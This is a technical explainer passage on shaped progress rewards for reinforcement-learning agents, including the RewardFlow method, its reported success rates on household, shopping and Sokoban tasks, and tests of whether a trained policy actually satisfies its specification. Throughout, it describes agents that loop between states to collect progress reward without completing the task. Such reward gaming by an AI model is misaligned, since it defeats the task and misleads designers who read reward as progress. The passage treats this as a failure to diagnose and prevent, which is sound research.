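A failed attempt can therefore still earn credit for reaching a node from which another attempt succeeded. Moving from three arrows away to two earns 0.081, and moving back loses 0.081. Without discounting, the rewards telescope, so those around a loop in the graph add up to zero. Feng and colleagues prove that a successful attempt has a higher total reward than a failed one from the same start if the graph includes all their steps and doesn't merge the failed ending with a success. They also prove that the graph never makes success look closer than it is, and gives the right distance once an attempt has followed a shortest path.

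The graph changes with every batch of attempts, but the program calculates all the rewards in a batch from one set of potentials. An agent therefore can't enter at one potential and leave at another, as the robot did. Until an attempt succeeds, every potential is 0, so the agent gets no progress reward for circling, but it also gets no guidance from the graph.

Before the agent trains on these rewards, the program adjusts them. At each node, it subtracts the average reward of the actions taken there and divides by the spread of those rewards, so the results no longer telescope. Suppose node x has a potential of 0.729 and node y has a potential of 0.81. At x, one action led to y and another changed nothing. At y, one action led forward to a potential of 0.9, one led back to x, and one led to a dead end. After the adjustment, going from x to y scores +1. Going back from y to x scores about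 +0.48, because the dead end lowered the average at y. The lap from x to y and back, which earned zero before the adjustment, now scores about +1.48.

This is less harmful than it looks, because the training rule uses each score to make that one action more or less likely and doesn't add up future scores as a return. At y the forward action scores about +0.91, so the agent still has more reason to go forward than back. The adjustment keeps the order of the actions at each node, and the only property it loses is that the scores around a loop add up to zero. A separate score for the outcome of the whole attempt also counts against an agent that circles until time runs out.

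The graph can still steer the agent toward a worse node when actions are risky, because it records the shortest successful path but not how often that path works. A node from which one attempt in ten succeeded in a single step has potential 0.9, while a node from which every attempt succeeded in three steps has 0.729, so the agent receives more reward for choosing the first.

Feng and colleagues report that RewardFlow had higher success rates than the other reinforcement-learning methods they tested on household tasks, online shopping and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, at every model size they tested. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it succeeded on 75.5% of household tasks, compared with 64.6% for GiGPO, the strongest alternative. GiGPO compares actions taken in the same situation but credits each only with what followed in its own attempt. Part of such a lead comes from cleaner data.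 In a separate comparison, GiGPO rose from 75.2% to 78.6% when it merged situations and removed invalid actions in the same way as RewardFlow, which reached 82.8%.

On household tasks, training on the progress score alone gave 7.0% success, below the untrained model's 13.5%. Training on the outcome score alone gave 59.4%, and training on both gave 75.5%. The success rate doesn't show whether the model trained only on progress was circling, stopping short or acting at random.

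### Checking satisfaction separately from reward

An agent's training reward cannot show whether the agent is looping, because looping is one way to earn it. For a co-safe task, the end-of-training test that Bacchiani lists can measure the probability that the trained policy brings the automaton to acceptance, without using any rewards.

If the designer has a model of the environment, the program can calculate this probability exactly. It fixes the policy and assigns a number P to each pair of environment state and automaton state. P is 1 where the automaton accepts, and everywhere else it is the average of P over the possible next pairs. For the robot that steps on and off a, this gives

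P(q0) = P(q1) and P(q1) = P(q0).

Any number satisfies both equations, including 1. The probability of reaching acceptance is the smallest solution, which here is 0. The program finds it by starting with 0 everywhere except at acceptance and repeating the averaging. If it started from 1, it would wrongly report that the loop always reaches acceptance.

The looping robot thus has a satisfaction probability of 0, and a robot that finishes at once has a probability of 1. Under the clipped progress reward at γ = 0.99, the looping robot ranks higher. A robot that stands on `a` forever also has a probability of 0, so the designer needs the count of repeated transitions to tell a loop from an early stop.

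The test also needs a deadline and must be run with the random actions used for exploration turned off. Suppose the looping robot steps onto b by accident on 1% of its visits to a. Given unlimited time, it completes the task with probability 1. In a 20-step episode, it completes the task about 10% of the time and averages about 9.7 in undiscounted progress reward, compared with 2 for finishing at once.

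Without a model, the designer must estimate the probability from test runs. If none of 100 independent runs succeeds, the true rate is below 3% with 95% confidence. These runs must use the true labels. Parac and colleagues leave shaping out of the returns they report, which removes any gain from a loop, but a return based on the agent's belief could still count a false detection as a success. They assume that the program receives the true outcome of each episode, for instance from a human supervisor, and a test can use that outcome directly.

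Actor-Predictor's second network could apply the test continuously, because its training data record whether the agent satisfied the specification. If a designer added such a predictor to an agent with a clipped progress reward and the agent settled into a loop, the predicted chance of success should fall towards 0 while the reward kept rising.
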